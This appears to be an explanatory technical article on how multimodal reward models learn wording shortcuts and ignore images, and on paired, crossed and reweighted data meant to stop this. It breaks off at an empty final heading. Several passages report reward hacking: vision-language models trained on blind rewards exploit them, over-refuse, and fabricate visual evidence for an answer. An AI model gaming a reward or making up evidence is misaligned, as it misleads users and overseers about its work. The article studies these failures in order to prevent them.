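# Minimal-pair preference data for making reward models use evidence

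## How a reward model can ignore the evidence, and how paired data is meant to stop it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number, or score, in place of a person's judgement of the answer. AI developers use these scores to pick the highest-scoring of many answers written by a system, or to train the system by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it step by step towards answers that score well. Both uses require so many judgements that asking people for each one would be far too slow and expensive.

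Whether an answer is correct often depends on grounding evidence, which is material outside the conversation such as a photograph, a document, or a video of a robot at work. A reward model usually receives this evidence with the question, but training does not force the model to use it. If the wording of the answers is enough to predict which one people preferred, the model can learn to judge the wording and ignore the evidence. Minimal-pair preference data is one remedy. Its training examples come in closely matched pairs (the same text with different evidence, or two answers that differ by one small edit), so wording predicts the preference much less well. A few lines of algebra show why this helps and what its limits are.

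### Learning a score from comparisons

Most reward models learn from preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual training objective from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. With the evidence written as a separate input, the loss for one preference pair is

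$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(e,q,a_c) - r(e,q,a_r)\big)$$

Here $e$ is the evidence, $q$ the question, $a_c$ the chosen answer and $a_r$ the rejected one. The reward model $r$ gives the chosen answer the score $r(e,q,a_c)$, and the margin is this score minus the rejected answer's score. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+\exp(-z))$, turns the margin into the probability that the chosen answer is preferred. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, which equals $\log(1+\exp(-\text{margin}))$. It is 0.13 for a margin of 2, 0.69 for a tie, and 2.13 for a margin of −2. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the dataset.

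The loss depends only on the margin between the two scores. Adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged, and that constant can differ between prompts. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that a score of 0.8 therefore has no stable meaning across prompts. What a reward model learns thus depends on which comparisons its developers give it. The evidence enters the loss only as an input to $r$. A function that gave each answer the same score whatever the photograph could still achieve a low loss if the text of the answers were enough to predict the labels.

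### What a blind reward does further down the line

Training a model on a reward that does not depend on the evidence gives it no incentive to use that evidence. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately used such a reward to train vision-language models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. The reward depended only on the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. In the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, the reward rose steadily during training, but a much larger model acting as judge rated the outputs almost a point lower on a ten-point scale than those from before reinforcement learning. The judge classed 42.6% of the new outputs as exploiting the reward. Larger models did better, but even at 32 billion parameters more than half of the outputs got worse. The paper also shows a model giving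 the correct answer on a chart-reading task but making up the visual evidence for it.

Yao and colleagues mostly used automatic rules as rewards, so their experiment shows how a blind reward affects the model trained on it, but not how a learned reward model becomes blind. It also suggests that simple fixes may fail. When they added a keyword check for visual evidence to a reward that already compared outputs with a reference answer, exploitation in the smallest model rose slightly, from 25.5% to 27.7%, because mentioning objects was enough to earn the bonus.

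Learned reward models can do harm too, even without reinforcement learning. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model generate 64 answers to each question and used a standard reward model to pick one. In three of nine combinations of training set and benchmark, the selected answers scored lower than the model's answers without selection. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists "language-biased guessing and bypassing vision" as a primary pattern of reward hacking in multimodal models.

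### Shortcuts, and two ways to look for them

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make an answer correct. Length is a familiar example. If people tended to choose the longer answer, a reward model can score well by measuring length. Other shortcuts come from general knowledge, or from one answer being correct much more often than the others. *NaturalBench* (2024), a test of vision-language models, collects examples of these from older benchmarks. One question asks whether there is a black giraffe in the image, and anyone who knows what giraffes look like can answer no without seeing it. Another asks whether an artwork exists in the form of a painting, and the correct answer is yes 97.5% of the time.

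A text-only baseline, a model trained or tested with the evidence removed, is the direct way to measure how much the text alone reveals about the preferred answer. Training without images shows how much of the dataset can be solved from wording. Removing images only at test time shows how much a particular model trained with images still relies on wording. On one of the datasets that Li, Wen and colleagues examined, a reward model trained and tested without images still picked the preferred answer 85.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

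A high text-only baseline suggests that a reward model may be ignoring the image, but doesn't prove it, because text and image may favor the same answer on most items and the model could be using both. An out-of-distribution test, which uses data from a different source or made by a different method than the training data, helps distinguish these cases. Shortcuts tend to depend on how one dataset's answers were written, so a model that relies on them should lose accuracy when the source changes. The same test is important for reward models trained on matched pairs, because a model that improves only on pairs made the same way may have replaced one shortcut with another.

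### Four kinds of pair

In one example of an edit, Li, Fan and colleagues take a caption about two brown horses beside a red fence and change the fence to blue. Suppose two photographs are nearly identical, except that the fence is red in the first and blue in the second. The question is "What colour is the fence?" Answer A is "The fence is red" and answer B is "The fence is blue".

| Kind of pair | Evidence | Answers | Correct label |
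|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-swap | photograph 1, then photograph 2 | the same text both times | reverses: A wins with 1, B wins with 2 |
| Answer-edit | photograph 1 only | A against B | A wins |
| Crossed | both photographs | both answers, in all four combinations | A fits only 1, B fits only 2 |
| Label-preserving | photograph 1, or the same scene in evening light | A, or A in other words | stays the same |

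An evidence-swap pair that offers both answers with both photographs already contains all four combinations of answer and photograph. Crossing differs in that training or testing compares the two answers for each photograph and also the two photographs for each answer.

### What pairing rules out

The question is the same throughout, so the score depends on the evidence $e$ and the answer $a$. Any such score splits into three parts:

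$$s(e,a) = t(a) + v(e) + j(e,a)$$

The text-only part $t$ depends on the answer alone, the evidence-only part $v$ on the photograph alone, and the joint part $j$ on how the two go together. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model additive if it has only the first two parts. The split is arbitrary without a further condition, because one could move a piece of $t$ into $j$. *DIME* (2022), a method for explaining multimodal models, makes the joint part unique by requiring it to average zero over all evidence for each text, and over all texts for each piece of evidence.

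Checking whether the fence is red requires the joint part, because adding a judgment of the sentence alone to a judgment of the photograph alone can't show whether the two match. To test whether models use a joint part on real data, Hessel and Lee removed it from trained models and measured how much performance fell. On GQA, a question-answering dataset whose makers balanced it to make guessing harder, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 41.0%. On seven tasks without this balancing, removing the joint part often reduced performance little or not at all, even for models built to combine text and image.

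Now take the evidence-swap pair. With photograph 1, the margin of A over B is

$$s(1,A) - s(1,B) = [t(A) - t(B)] + [j(1,A) - j(1,B)]$$

The evidence-only part has dropped out, because both answers come with the same photograph. If the scorer uses text alone, the second bracket is zero as well and the margin is $d = t(A) - t(B)$. With photograph 2 the text is unchanged, so the margin of A over B is still $d$, but now B is the right answer. The Bradley-Terry losses for the two items add up to

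$$\log(1+\exp(-d)) + \log(1+\exp(d))$$

The slope of this sum is $\sigma(d) - \sigma(-d)$, which is zero only at $d = 0$, and the curve bends upwards everywhere, so $d = 0$ is its only minimum. The loss there is $2\log 2$, about 1.39. A text preference of $d = 2$ raises it to 2.25. Accuracy is 50% for a text preference of any size, because preferring A is right only with the first photograph and preferring B is right only with the second.

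A text preference $d$ still doesn't reduce the loss once the model has started to use the photographs. Suppose the joint part contributes a margin $m$ in the right direction with both photographs. The total loss becomes $\log(1+\exp(-m-d)) + \log(1+\exp(-m+d))$, which for any fixed $m$ is again lowest at $d = 0$. The argument requires only that the text be identical and the labels opposite, so it covers every textual shortcut, including those nobody has thought of, and not just particular features such as length or tone. If a photograph is mislabelled but the two labels still differ, a text preference still doesn't reduce the loss, though the joint part learns something false.

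An answer-edit pair gives less protection against a scorer that ignores the image. With only photograph 1 in the data, half of the sum is missing, and a text-only scorer can keep lowering the remaining half, $\log(1+\exp(-d))$, by increasing $d$. Author, length and style are nearly constant within the pair, so a scorer gains little from them, but it can still use the edited words. If "red fence" is a more common phrase than "blue fence", or if the edit made the sentence slightly odd, the scorer can pick the right answer from the text alone. *BiVLC* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2024) reports that text-only models beat the best multimodal models on two earlier benchmarks, where simple rules had generated the incorrect captions and many of them were nonsensical or ungrammatical.

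One can also hold the answer constant and compare photographs: "The fence is red" should score higher with photograph 1 than with photograph 2. The margin is then

$$s(1,A) - s(2,A) = [v(1) - v(2)] + [j(1,A) - j(2,A)]$$

and the text-only part cancels exactly. The evidence-only part does not. If someone made photograph 2 by recolouring the fence in photograph 1, a scorer can win by detecting the traces of editing and giving every edited image a lower score, without reading the answer. Such traces are easy to find. Miranda and colleagues built a test set of 2,933 instances, each with a natural photograph, its caption, an altered caption and a computer-generated image to match the alteration. Two classifiers that they trained to tell generated images from natural ones were right every time.

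Crossing closes this route too. Add the comparison for answer B, where photograph 2 should win, and write $h = v(1) - v(2)$. An evidence-only scorer has a margin of $h$ in the right direction on the first comparison and $h$ in the wrong direction on the second. That is the earlier sum with $h$ in place of $d$, with its minimum at zero and its accuracy stuck at 50%. All four scores together give

$$s(1,A) + s(2,B) - s(1,B) - s(2,A)$$

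in which every $t$ and every $v$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only joint terms survive. A scorer that gets all four comparisons right must make this quantity positive, and for an additive scorer it is always exactly zero.

### What pairing leaves open

The algebra forces the model to use a joint part but doesn't determine which one. In the fence example, a scorer could check whether the colour word in the answer matches a colour anywhere in the photograph. This check depends on both inputs and gets all four combinations right, but it will fail on a blue fence in front of a red barn, because both "blue" and "red" match a colour in the photograph.

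Miranda and colleagues found a cue of this sort in their own crossed data. Generated images belong with altered captions and natural images with original ones, so a system can match natural with natural and generated with generated. With one detector for images and another for text, this method picked the right caption for both images in 75% of instances, where chance is 25%. It did poorly at picking the right image for each caption, because the text detector was weak, and it got both tasks right in only 26% of instances. A model of similar size trained on crossed pairs reached 69%, so the cue did not account for that model's success.

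Their results also depend heavily on the type of edit. Some altered captions replace a word, as with the fence. Others rearrange the same words, so that a black dog and a white cat become a white dog and a black cat. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to captions, got all four combinations right in 57% of the replacement instances but only 14% of the rearranged ones, which is below the 17% that random scores achieve. A model can handle replacements by matching words to objects, but this doesn't help with rearrangements. Training on almost 300,000 crossed instances raised the figures to 77% and 28%, but the gap remained. It is hard to know how much of the remaining gap is due to the pairs, since the researchers estimate that around 61% of the training instances were faulty or ambiguous.

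The similarity between the members of a pair matters for the same reason. Li, Fan and colleagues analyse the case where the rejected caption comes from another image. The ideal score then measures how strongly caption and image share a topic, and it can be the same for an accurate and an inaccurate caption on that topic. For a picture of horses, a model can reject a caption about a kitchen by topic alone, without checking details such as the fence.

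A reward model can also fail in the opposite direction, by reacting to irrelevant changes. Label-preserving pairs train it to ignore these changes, which pairs whose label always changes cannot do. *DynaCF* (2026) uses label-preserving pairs to measure how strongly a reward model reacts to surface style. It rewrites the chosen answer to neutralise features such as formatting, length or tone while keeping the content, then records how much the margin over the rejected answer moves and whether the preference flips. The Bradley-Terry loss can also express a tie between two such versions of an answer, if the training data contain the comparison once in each order. The two losses then add up to the sum derived above for evidence-swap pairs, which is smallest when the scores are equal.

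Then there is the rest of the training data. Few developers would train on matched pairs alone, and on ordinary preference pairs the shortcut still works. Take a text-only scorer that is right on 85.5% of ordinary pairs, and let evidence-swap pairs make up 20% of the data. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.8 \times 85.5\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 78.4\%$$

Evidence-swap pairs would have to make up about 72% of the data to lower the accuracy of a scorer that ignores the evidence to 60%. If the scorer relies on a single textual cue, equally strong in both kinds of data, the margin that minimizes the loss is $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of items on which the cue is right. This margin is 1.77 on the ordinary pairs alone and 1.29 on the mixture, so the cue loses about a quarter of its weight but remains useful.

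This limit applies to scoring from the text alone, and a model that also uses the photographs can exceed it. The pairs increase the benefit of using the photographs, since a text-only scorer has 14.5 points of error left to remove without the pairs and 21.6 with them. But most of the easy progress still comes from the text, and a model that learns textual patterns more easily than visual ones may well learn the textual ones first.

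All of this assumes that the two items in each pair differ in the way they are supposed to, and making such pairs takes work. For *NaturalBench*, annotators went through about 2,000 pairs of similar photographs and threw out around 800 because one caption could describe both images. Miranda and colleagues discarded 61% of their candidates. VQA v2, the first large balanced dataset of this type, relied on people to search for a similar image with a different answer to the same question.

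### Counting pairs instead of items

Ordinary accuracy hides the difference between a model that looks and one that guesses well. Pair accuracy brings it out: it is the share of pairs in which the model is right on both members. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, write it as an average of products,

$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} C_{k,1}\,C_{k,2}$$

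where $N$ is the number of pairs and $C_{k,1}$ is 1 if the model is right on the first member of pair $k$ and 0 if it is wrong, with $C_{k,2}$ the same for the second member. They also prove that a model blind to the evidence scores zero, as long as its output involves no randomness and the two correct answers differ. The proof is short. The text is the same for both members, so the blind model gives the same answer twice. No answer is correct for both, so at least one factor in every product is zero. For a reward model the argument runs through the margin: if A outscores B with photograph 1 on wording alone, it does so with photograph 2 as well.

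A blind model that answers consistently scores 0% when graded by pair, which is more telling than the 50% it scores when graded by item. It even does worse than a model that flips a coin for each photograph, which gets 25% of pairs. Grading by pair also separates models that have the same accuracy by item. For example, a reward model that uses the photograph in half of the pairs and goes by wording in the rest is right on 75% of the items but only 50% of the pairs, which is the share it solved using the photograph. A blind model can score above zero on label-preserving pairs, where giving the same answer twice is correct, so a test should report those separately.

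There are stricter versions for crossed pairs. *Winoground* (2022), a test with two images and two captions per example, gives a text score for choosing the right caption for both images, an image score for choosing the right image for both captions, and a group score for doing both. An additive scorer gets zero on all three because of the cancellation described above. However, high scores are weaker evidence than low ones. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, note that a test made of small edits can show that a model is wrong near an example but not that it is right, because nobody can label every possible edit. For example, a scorer may judge red and blue fences correctly and still fail on a green one.

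*NaturalBench* provides a practical check on the theory. It fine-tuned GPT-3.5, without images, on half of each of several older benchmarks and tested it on the other half. GPT-3.5 scored well above chance and sometimes matched a model that had the images. The paper's own benchmark combines two images with two questions and gives a point only if the answers to all four combinations are right. After the same procedure on this benchmark, GPT-3.5 scored at chance, while GPT-4o, fine-tuned with the images, gained 10 points.

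## Multimodal reward models that score answers almost as well without the image

*The Devil Is in the Details* provides the most detailed evidence that multimodal reward models learn from wording. Li, Wen and colleagues trained reward models on three public datasets, with and without the images, and tested each model on all three.

### Three datasets and nine tests

The reward models start from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score, then trained the model with the Bradley-Terry loss for one pass over the data. They kept the image encoder fixed.

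All three datasets contain questions about images and requests to describe them, but their preferences were obtained in different ways. For VLFeedback, OpenAI's vision-language model GPT-4V judged four answers to each of about 80,000 instructions. For RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in a model's answers to roughly 5,700 instructions. POVID has about 17,000 instructions, each with a good answer and a copy into which GPT-4V inserted errors. The training and test parts of each dataset share no images.

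| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Accuracy averaged 91.4% in the three same-source tests and 68.1% in the six cross-source tests, where guessing would give 50%. The amount of training data doesn't explain the differences between datasets. A model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8% on the other two sources, while the model trained on over 16,000 POVID instructions averaged 53.9%.

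A drop between sources could mean that GPT-4V and human annotators prefer different things, so the researchers removed the images. Trained and tested on text alone, the models scored 85.4% on VLFeedback, 99.5% on POVID and 85.5% on RLHF-V, an average loss of only 1.2 points. Models trained with images lost 2.8 points on average when tested without them. The wording of the answers is therefore enough to predict nearly all the labels that the full models get right, though this does not yet prove that the full models rely on it.

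### When the text-only shortcut fails

To find out whether they do, Li and colleagues looked at cross-source pairs on which the text points the wrong way. They took the text-only copy of each reward model, trained on the same data without images, and used it to split each cross-source test set into the pairs it got right and the pairs it got wrong. Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD) is the difference in the accuracy of the full model, which does see the images, between the two parts:

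$$\text{SFD} = \text{Acc}(\text{copy right}) - \text{Acc}(\text{copy wrong})$$

SFD would be 100 points for a model that always agreed with its text-only copy and zero for a model whose mistakes were unrelated to the copy's. The six values ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 and averaged 39.5. Suppose the copy is right on 60% of a test set, and the full model has an accuracy of 68.1% and an SFD of 39.5. The full model is then right on 83.9% of the pairs the copy gets right, but on only 44.4% of the pairs the copy gets wrong, which is worse than guessing.

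SFD probably overstates the reliance on text somewhat. Some pairs are mislabelled or hard for any model, and two models with the same starting weights and training data will share some mistakes unrelated to the missing image. Splitting the test set with a second image-trained model would measure this effect. Still, an average of 39.5 points is a lot for shared difficulty to explain, especially since removing the images made so little difference within each source.

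InternVL2 cuts each image into smaller pieces, and letting it see more detail by raising the maximum from 6 pieces to 12 hardly reduced SFD. Using a larger model did not solve the problem either, as models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters all did poorly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V.

### How POVID's edits gave the answer away

POVID uses answer-edit pairs, which are supposed to make shortcuts harder. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, took 17,000 answers from an existing training set as the chosen ones and had GPT-4V write a flawed version of each. GPT-4V added objects that tend to occur with those in the picture, altered the relations between objects, or changed attributes such as colour. One caption describes two men in a small boat with a television on board. The rejected version adds fishing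 poles, mentions them three times, and adds "their relaxing day on the water" to the last sentence.

POVID's edits are much larger than changing a red fence to a blue one. GPT-4V also always edits a correct answer into an incorrect one, so any pattern it leaves in its edits predicts the label. A reward model trained on these pairs was right on 100.0% of POVID's own test pairs, and on 99.5% when trained and tested without images, but on only 47.8% of RLHF-V's test pairs.

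Answer length seems to explain little of the text-only models' accuracy. The chosen answer is longer in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, compared with 59.8% for VLFeedback and 67.8% for RLHF-V. If the test sets are similar, always picking the shorter answer would be right on at most 68.5% of POVID and 32.2% of RLHF-V. A preference for shorter answers may therefore help explain why the POVID model did worse than guessing on RLHF-V, but it can't account for the model's 99.5% accuracy on POVID. Li and colleagues tested the effect of length by dropping test pairs until chosen and rejected answers were balanced in length. A model relying on length alone would have fallen to about 50%, but the text-only models lost only a little accuracy.

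The researchers' explanation, based on reading examples, is that GPT-4V's insertions often add description the question did not ask for, and that the models learned to give answers with such description lower scores. When the researchers slightly reworded both answers in one pair, the full model and the text-only copy both failed to score the better answer higher. This one example illustrates the cue but doesn't show how much of the 99.5% it accounts for.

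The weakness comes from making the edit in only one direction. If the dataset also had a photograph of two men fishing from a boat, with the labels reversed, the fishing poles alone would not predict the label. Developers can also design caption edits that leave fewer traces in the text.

### Weighting examples by the failures of a text-only copy

Li and colleagues chose to leave the data alone and change how much each example counts. They train two copies of the reward model side by side, one with images and one without. If $L_i$ is the loss of the image copy on example $i$ and $L_i^{t}$ the loss of the text-only copy, the example gets the weight

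$$w_i = \frac{L_i^{t}}{L_i + L_i^{t}}$$

and the image copy minimises the average of $w_i L_i$. The weight counts as a constant in each update, so the model cannot reduce its loss by manipulating the weight. After training, the developers discard the text-only copy, and using the reward model costs no more than before.

Suppose the image copy scores both answers equally on two examples, so its loss is 0.69 on each. On the first example, the text-only copy scores the right answer higher by 2. Its loss is 0.13, and the example's weight is 0.13/(0.69 + 0.13), or about 0.15. On the second, the text-only copy scores the wrong answer higher by 2. Its loss is 2.13 and the weight is about 0.75, so this example counts almost five times as much as the first.

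The paper also gives an information-theoretic reading. Let $\rho$ be the share of the uncertainty about the label, once the text is known, that the image removes. If the two losses approximate the uncertainty without and with the image, the second is $(1-\rho)$ times the first and the weight becomes

$$w \approx \frac{1}{2-\rho}$$

This rises from one half, when the image adds no information, to one, when the image determines the label. It describes well-trained models on average, but single examples can fall below one half, as in the calculation above.

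Average accuracy across sources rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy within sources fell from 91.4% to 90.2%, and SFD fell in all six cross-source tests. That cross-source gain of 10.4 points was for the largest model, and the models with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points. The researchers also used the weighted reward models for best-of-64 selection on three benchmarks graded by GPT-4o. MM-Vet covers a range of visual skills, LLaVA-Bench measures helpfulness, and MMHal-V penalises made-up content.

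| Training data | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard → weighted | 49.0 → 50.2 | 80.5 → 84.7 | 3.70 → 3.74 |
| POVID, standard → weighted | 46.7 → 47.3 | 69.6 → 73.8 | 3.43 → 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard → weighted | 39.9 → 44.5 | 73.1 → 79.6 | 3.55 → 3.61 |

Weighting helped in all nine cases. In the three combinations where selection had lowered scores, weighting raised them above what they were without selection. Some of the gains are small enough to be noise.

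The method depends on having examples that the text-only copy gets wrong. On POVID, the copy fails on 0.5% of test pairs, and at that rate the training set would contain only about 80 such examples. The weighting still improved the POVID model, perhaps because the weights are informative until the copy learns the shortcut.

### Is it impractical to clean the data?

Li and colleagues considered removing the shortcuts during annotation but rejected the idea as impractical. They argue that even large and varied datasets contain many shortcuts, some of which people may not be able to detect. Their length test supports this, because balancing length, the most familiar cue, barely reduced the text-only models' accuracy.

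The argument works against removing cues one at a time, but it doesn't apply to evidence-swap pairs, which cancel textual cues without anyone having to identify them. None of the three datasets was built from such pairs, so the experiments don't show how well they would work. The argument does apply to answer-edit pairs, as POVID shows, and to cues outside the text, such as traces of editing in an altered photograph. The paper doesn't address whether finding enough second images would be too expensive.

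Weighting and pairing could also be combined. A text-only copy cannot get its average loss on evidence-swap pairs below 0.69, so these pairs would tend to get more weight than ordinary pairs in which the text alone reveals the preferred answer.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, are more optimistic about cleaning. They agree that reward models trained on data with inserted errors generalise poorly because they learn the pattern of the edits. They therefore draw both answers from the same model, so that the chosen and rejected answers share a style, and have GPT-5.2 score them against a reference answer. Reward models trained on this data beat models trained on equal amounts of data from four public datasets by 5 to 13 points overall on three benchmarks. Better labels may explain part of this gain, since few of the older datasets had reference answers to check against. The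 two answers also don't always share a style, because when all the sampled answers were poor, another model was shown the reference answer and wrote a better one.

Overall benchmark accuracy is a weak test of whether such cleaning makes a reward model use the image, because an average can hide failures on the items that depend on it. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language reward model on Olmo-2, a preference dataset with no images. It scored 71.4% on Multimodal RewardBench, a broad test that includes mathematics and safety, while the same model trained on the image dataset MMPR scored 69.8%. But on the part of another benchmark that deals with made-up image content, the model scored 57.6% when trained on Olmo-2 and 95.5% when trained on MMPR.

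A more direct test changes the image and keeps the text. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, edited images so that a false statement in a piece of reasoning became true, and recorded how often a model's verdict changed. They then subtracted how often it changed when they only re-encoded the image. A model that ignores the image scores zero. VisualPRM-8B, a reward model trained to score reasoning steps, averaged 0.57 over four datasets, so not all trained reward models ignore the image.

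Low scores are harder to interpret, because a model may look at the image and miss the edit. Llama-3.2-Vision scored zero on 22 science questions, yet on the unedited images it always preferred correct reasoning to a version with an inserted visual error. Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that it was using the image. Their conclusion assumes that the inserted errors can't be detected from the text alone, and POVID shows that such errors sometimes can be.

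### Training a model on rewards that do not check the image

Reinforcement learning optimizes against a reward more strongly than picking from 64 finished answers does. Several experiments from 2026 trained vision-language models using automatic rules as rewards, rather than learned reward models. These rules compare the final answer with a reference answer and never check whether it came from the image.

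*SeePhys Pro* (2026), a study built around physics problems with diagrams, tested what a model learns when the images are hidden during training, using problems that require the image. Once a model with 7 billion parameters had learned the answer format, further training with images added 21.2 points on the mathematics test MMK12, and training without them added 19.1. On another test, MathVerse, the gains were 9.6 points with images and 3.9 without. The gains from training without images shrank as the researchers deleted more of the text, which suggests that these gains came mainly from hints left in the wording.

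Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, hid the images after training instead. One model lost little accuracy without them, and another, trained with a different algorithm, gained 3.5 points on the mathematics benchmark MathVista. The paper's remedy, which resembles paired data, trains the model to move its output on the original image away from its output on a partly masked copy and towards its output on a copy with added noise. Average accuracy on six general benchmarks rose from 62.0% to 65.2%. But a masked image, unlike a second photograph, has no correct answer of its own, so the model learns that its output should change without learning what the new output should be.

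The attempt by Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, shows how this can go wrong. Xu trained a video model on answer correctness and measured how often its answers stayed the same after the frames had been shuffled. The share was between 75% and 78% until about step 16 of training and reached about 91% within roughly a dozen steps. Xu then added a penalty for every correct answer that shuffling did not change:

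$$r = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f - \lambda h$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer, $f$ is 1 for the right format, $h$ is 1 for a correct answer that stays the same after shuffling, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The share of unchanged answers settled at 67% with $\lambda = 1$ and at 48% with $\lambda = 2$. The penalty worked best when it was applied before the jump, bringing the share down to 60%. When it was applied after the jump, the share stayed between 78% and 88%.

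Accuracy fell too, from 82% without the penalty to 61% and 55%. Xu thinks the penalty mostly removed correct answers the model had reached without watching the video. The formula suggests another cause. With $\lambda = 1$, a correct, well-formatted answer earns 0 if the model also gives it when the frames are shuffled, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. Many questions about a video don't depend on the order of the frames, and on those the reward favours wrong answers. In effect, Xu treated every video and its shuffled copy as an evidence-swap pair without checking that the correct answer changes.

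A reward can also use a second model to check the evidence. Yao and colleagues had a large vision-language model do this on chart questions, and exploitation fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Their keyword check for visual evidence had made exploitation slightly worse, but it was on a different task, so the two results are only loosely comparable. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, studied models that answer questions about the sound of a video and found that the picture influenced the answers about as much as the sound did. Rewards from a judge, meant to encourage use of the right source, instead increased the picture's influence.

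Changing the data worked better. Ma and Lin took two real clips with the same question and different answers, combined each picture with each soundtrack, and labelled all four combinations by the sound. As with other crossed pairs, neither the picture alone nor whether it came from the same clip as the sound then predicts the label. They trained the answering model directly on about 6,200 such combinations, without a reward model. The picture's share of the influence on the answer fell by 59.9%, and when picture and sound disagreed, the model followed the sound 13.7 percentage points more often. The improvement carried over to a dataset and a benchmark that the model had not trained on, and it remained after further reinforcement learning.

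## VQA v2: the same question on two similar images

A decade earlier, researchers in visual question answering (VQA) tried keeping the question fixed and changing the evidence. In this task, a model receives a photograph and a question, such as "What sport is this?", and returns a short answer. The models of that period scored up to a few thousand candidate answers and returned the one with the highest score, so they could learn to ignore the photograph, just as a reward model can learn to ignore evidence. The first large VQA dataset, from 2015, has 614,000 questions about 204,000 photographs, with answers from ten people for each question. A model's answer earns full credit if at least three of the ten people gave it, and partial credit if only one or two did.

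Models could answer many of these questions without the photograph. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot et al., 2016) reports that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began with "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began with "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began with "Do you see a" scored 87%. One reason is that people wrote the questions while looking at the photographs, so they seldom asked about a clock tower unless they could see one.

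### Editing clip art until the answer flips

The first attempt at a remedy used clip-art scenes. In *Yin and Yang*, Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) showed online workers a scene with a yes/no question and asked them to change the scene as little as possible so that the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. Workers were to try changing faces and poses first, then moving objects, and only then adding or removing them.

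The balanced training set was about as large as the old one, so the comparison controls for the amount of training data. The last column of the table gives pair accuracy.

| Model and training data | Old test | Balanced test | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, old data | 78.90% | 65.98% | 0% |
| With scenes, old data | 79.20% | 68.08% | 9.84% |
| Text only, balanced data | 60.80% | 63.33% | 0% |
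| With scenes, balanced data | 72.80% | 74.65% | 34.73% |

After training on the old data, the model with scenes beat the text-only model by just 0.3 points on the old test. After balanced training, it led by 12 points on the same test, having learned to use the scenes. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 points on the balanced test but fell by 6.4 on the old one, because the wording shortcuts it no longer used still worked there.

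For about 6% of the balanced test questions, workers couldn't make a second scene with the clip art available. The library contained no rain, for example, so the answer to "Is it raining?" was always no, and a model could answer correctly without looking at the scene. For another 15% of the questions, the ten people who answered for the new scene mostly disagreed with the answer its maker intended.

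### Searching for a second photograph

Workers could not rearrange real photographs in this way, so Goyal and colleagues had them search for a second one. For each question in the 2015 dataset, the procedure for VQA v2 was as follows:

1. The researchers represented every photograph by the activations in a late layer of VGGNet, an image-recognition network, and found the 24 photographs closest to the original.
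2. A worker saw these 24 photographs with the question and the original answer, and picked one for which the question made sense but the answer was different. "What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if the photograph shows a woman. If nothing fitted, the worker chose "not possible".
3. Ten other workers answered the question for the new photograph, and their most common answer became its label.

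This added about 195,000 images to the training set, 93,000 to the validation set and 191,000 to the test set, which nearly doubled the dataset. Collecting ten answers for each new image required about 4.8 million answers, and each of the 614,000 questions also required a search through 24 photographs.

Workers chose "not possible" for 22% of the questions. Sometimes the object was so small that the similar photographs didn't contain it. In other cases, a different answer would have required a photograph of something rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. About 9% of questions had a second photograph, but its most common answer was the same as the original. Nearly a third of the questions therefore had no working pair, and these probably include many that are best answered from general knowledge. A text-only model still scored 67% on the yes/no questions in the new test set.

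### Why balance is needed within each question

Balancing the answers over the whole dataset, for instance by collecting as many "no" answers as "yes" answers, would have been much cheaper, but it would not have stopped a text-only model from predicting answers from the questions. In the 2015 dataset, the answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" was yes 98% of the time. Suppose a dataset contains 100 such questions and 100 of another kind, for which the answer is no 98% of the time. Half of all answers are yes, but a model that distinguishes the two kinds of question can be right 98% of the time without any images.

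In the notation of Goyal and colleagues, the distribution that matters is $P(A|Q)$, the distribution of answers given the question, rather than the overall distribution $P(A)$. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. In the example, the entropy of $P(A)$ is one bit, but the entropy of $P(A|Q)$ is only 0.14 bits, so the photograph can add almost no information about the answer once the question is known. If every question had one photograph with the answer yes and one with the answer no, the entropy of $P(A|Q)$ would also be one bit. In VQA v2, the average entropy of the answers within each type of question rose by 56%.

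### How much of the gain came from pairing?

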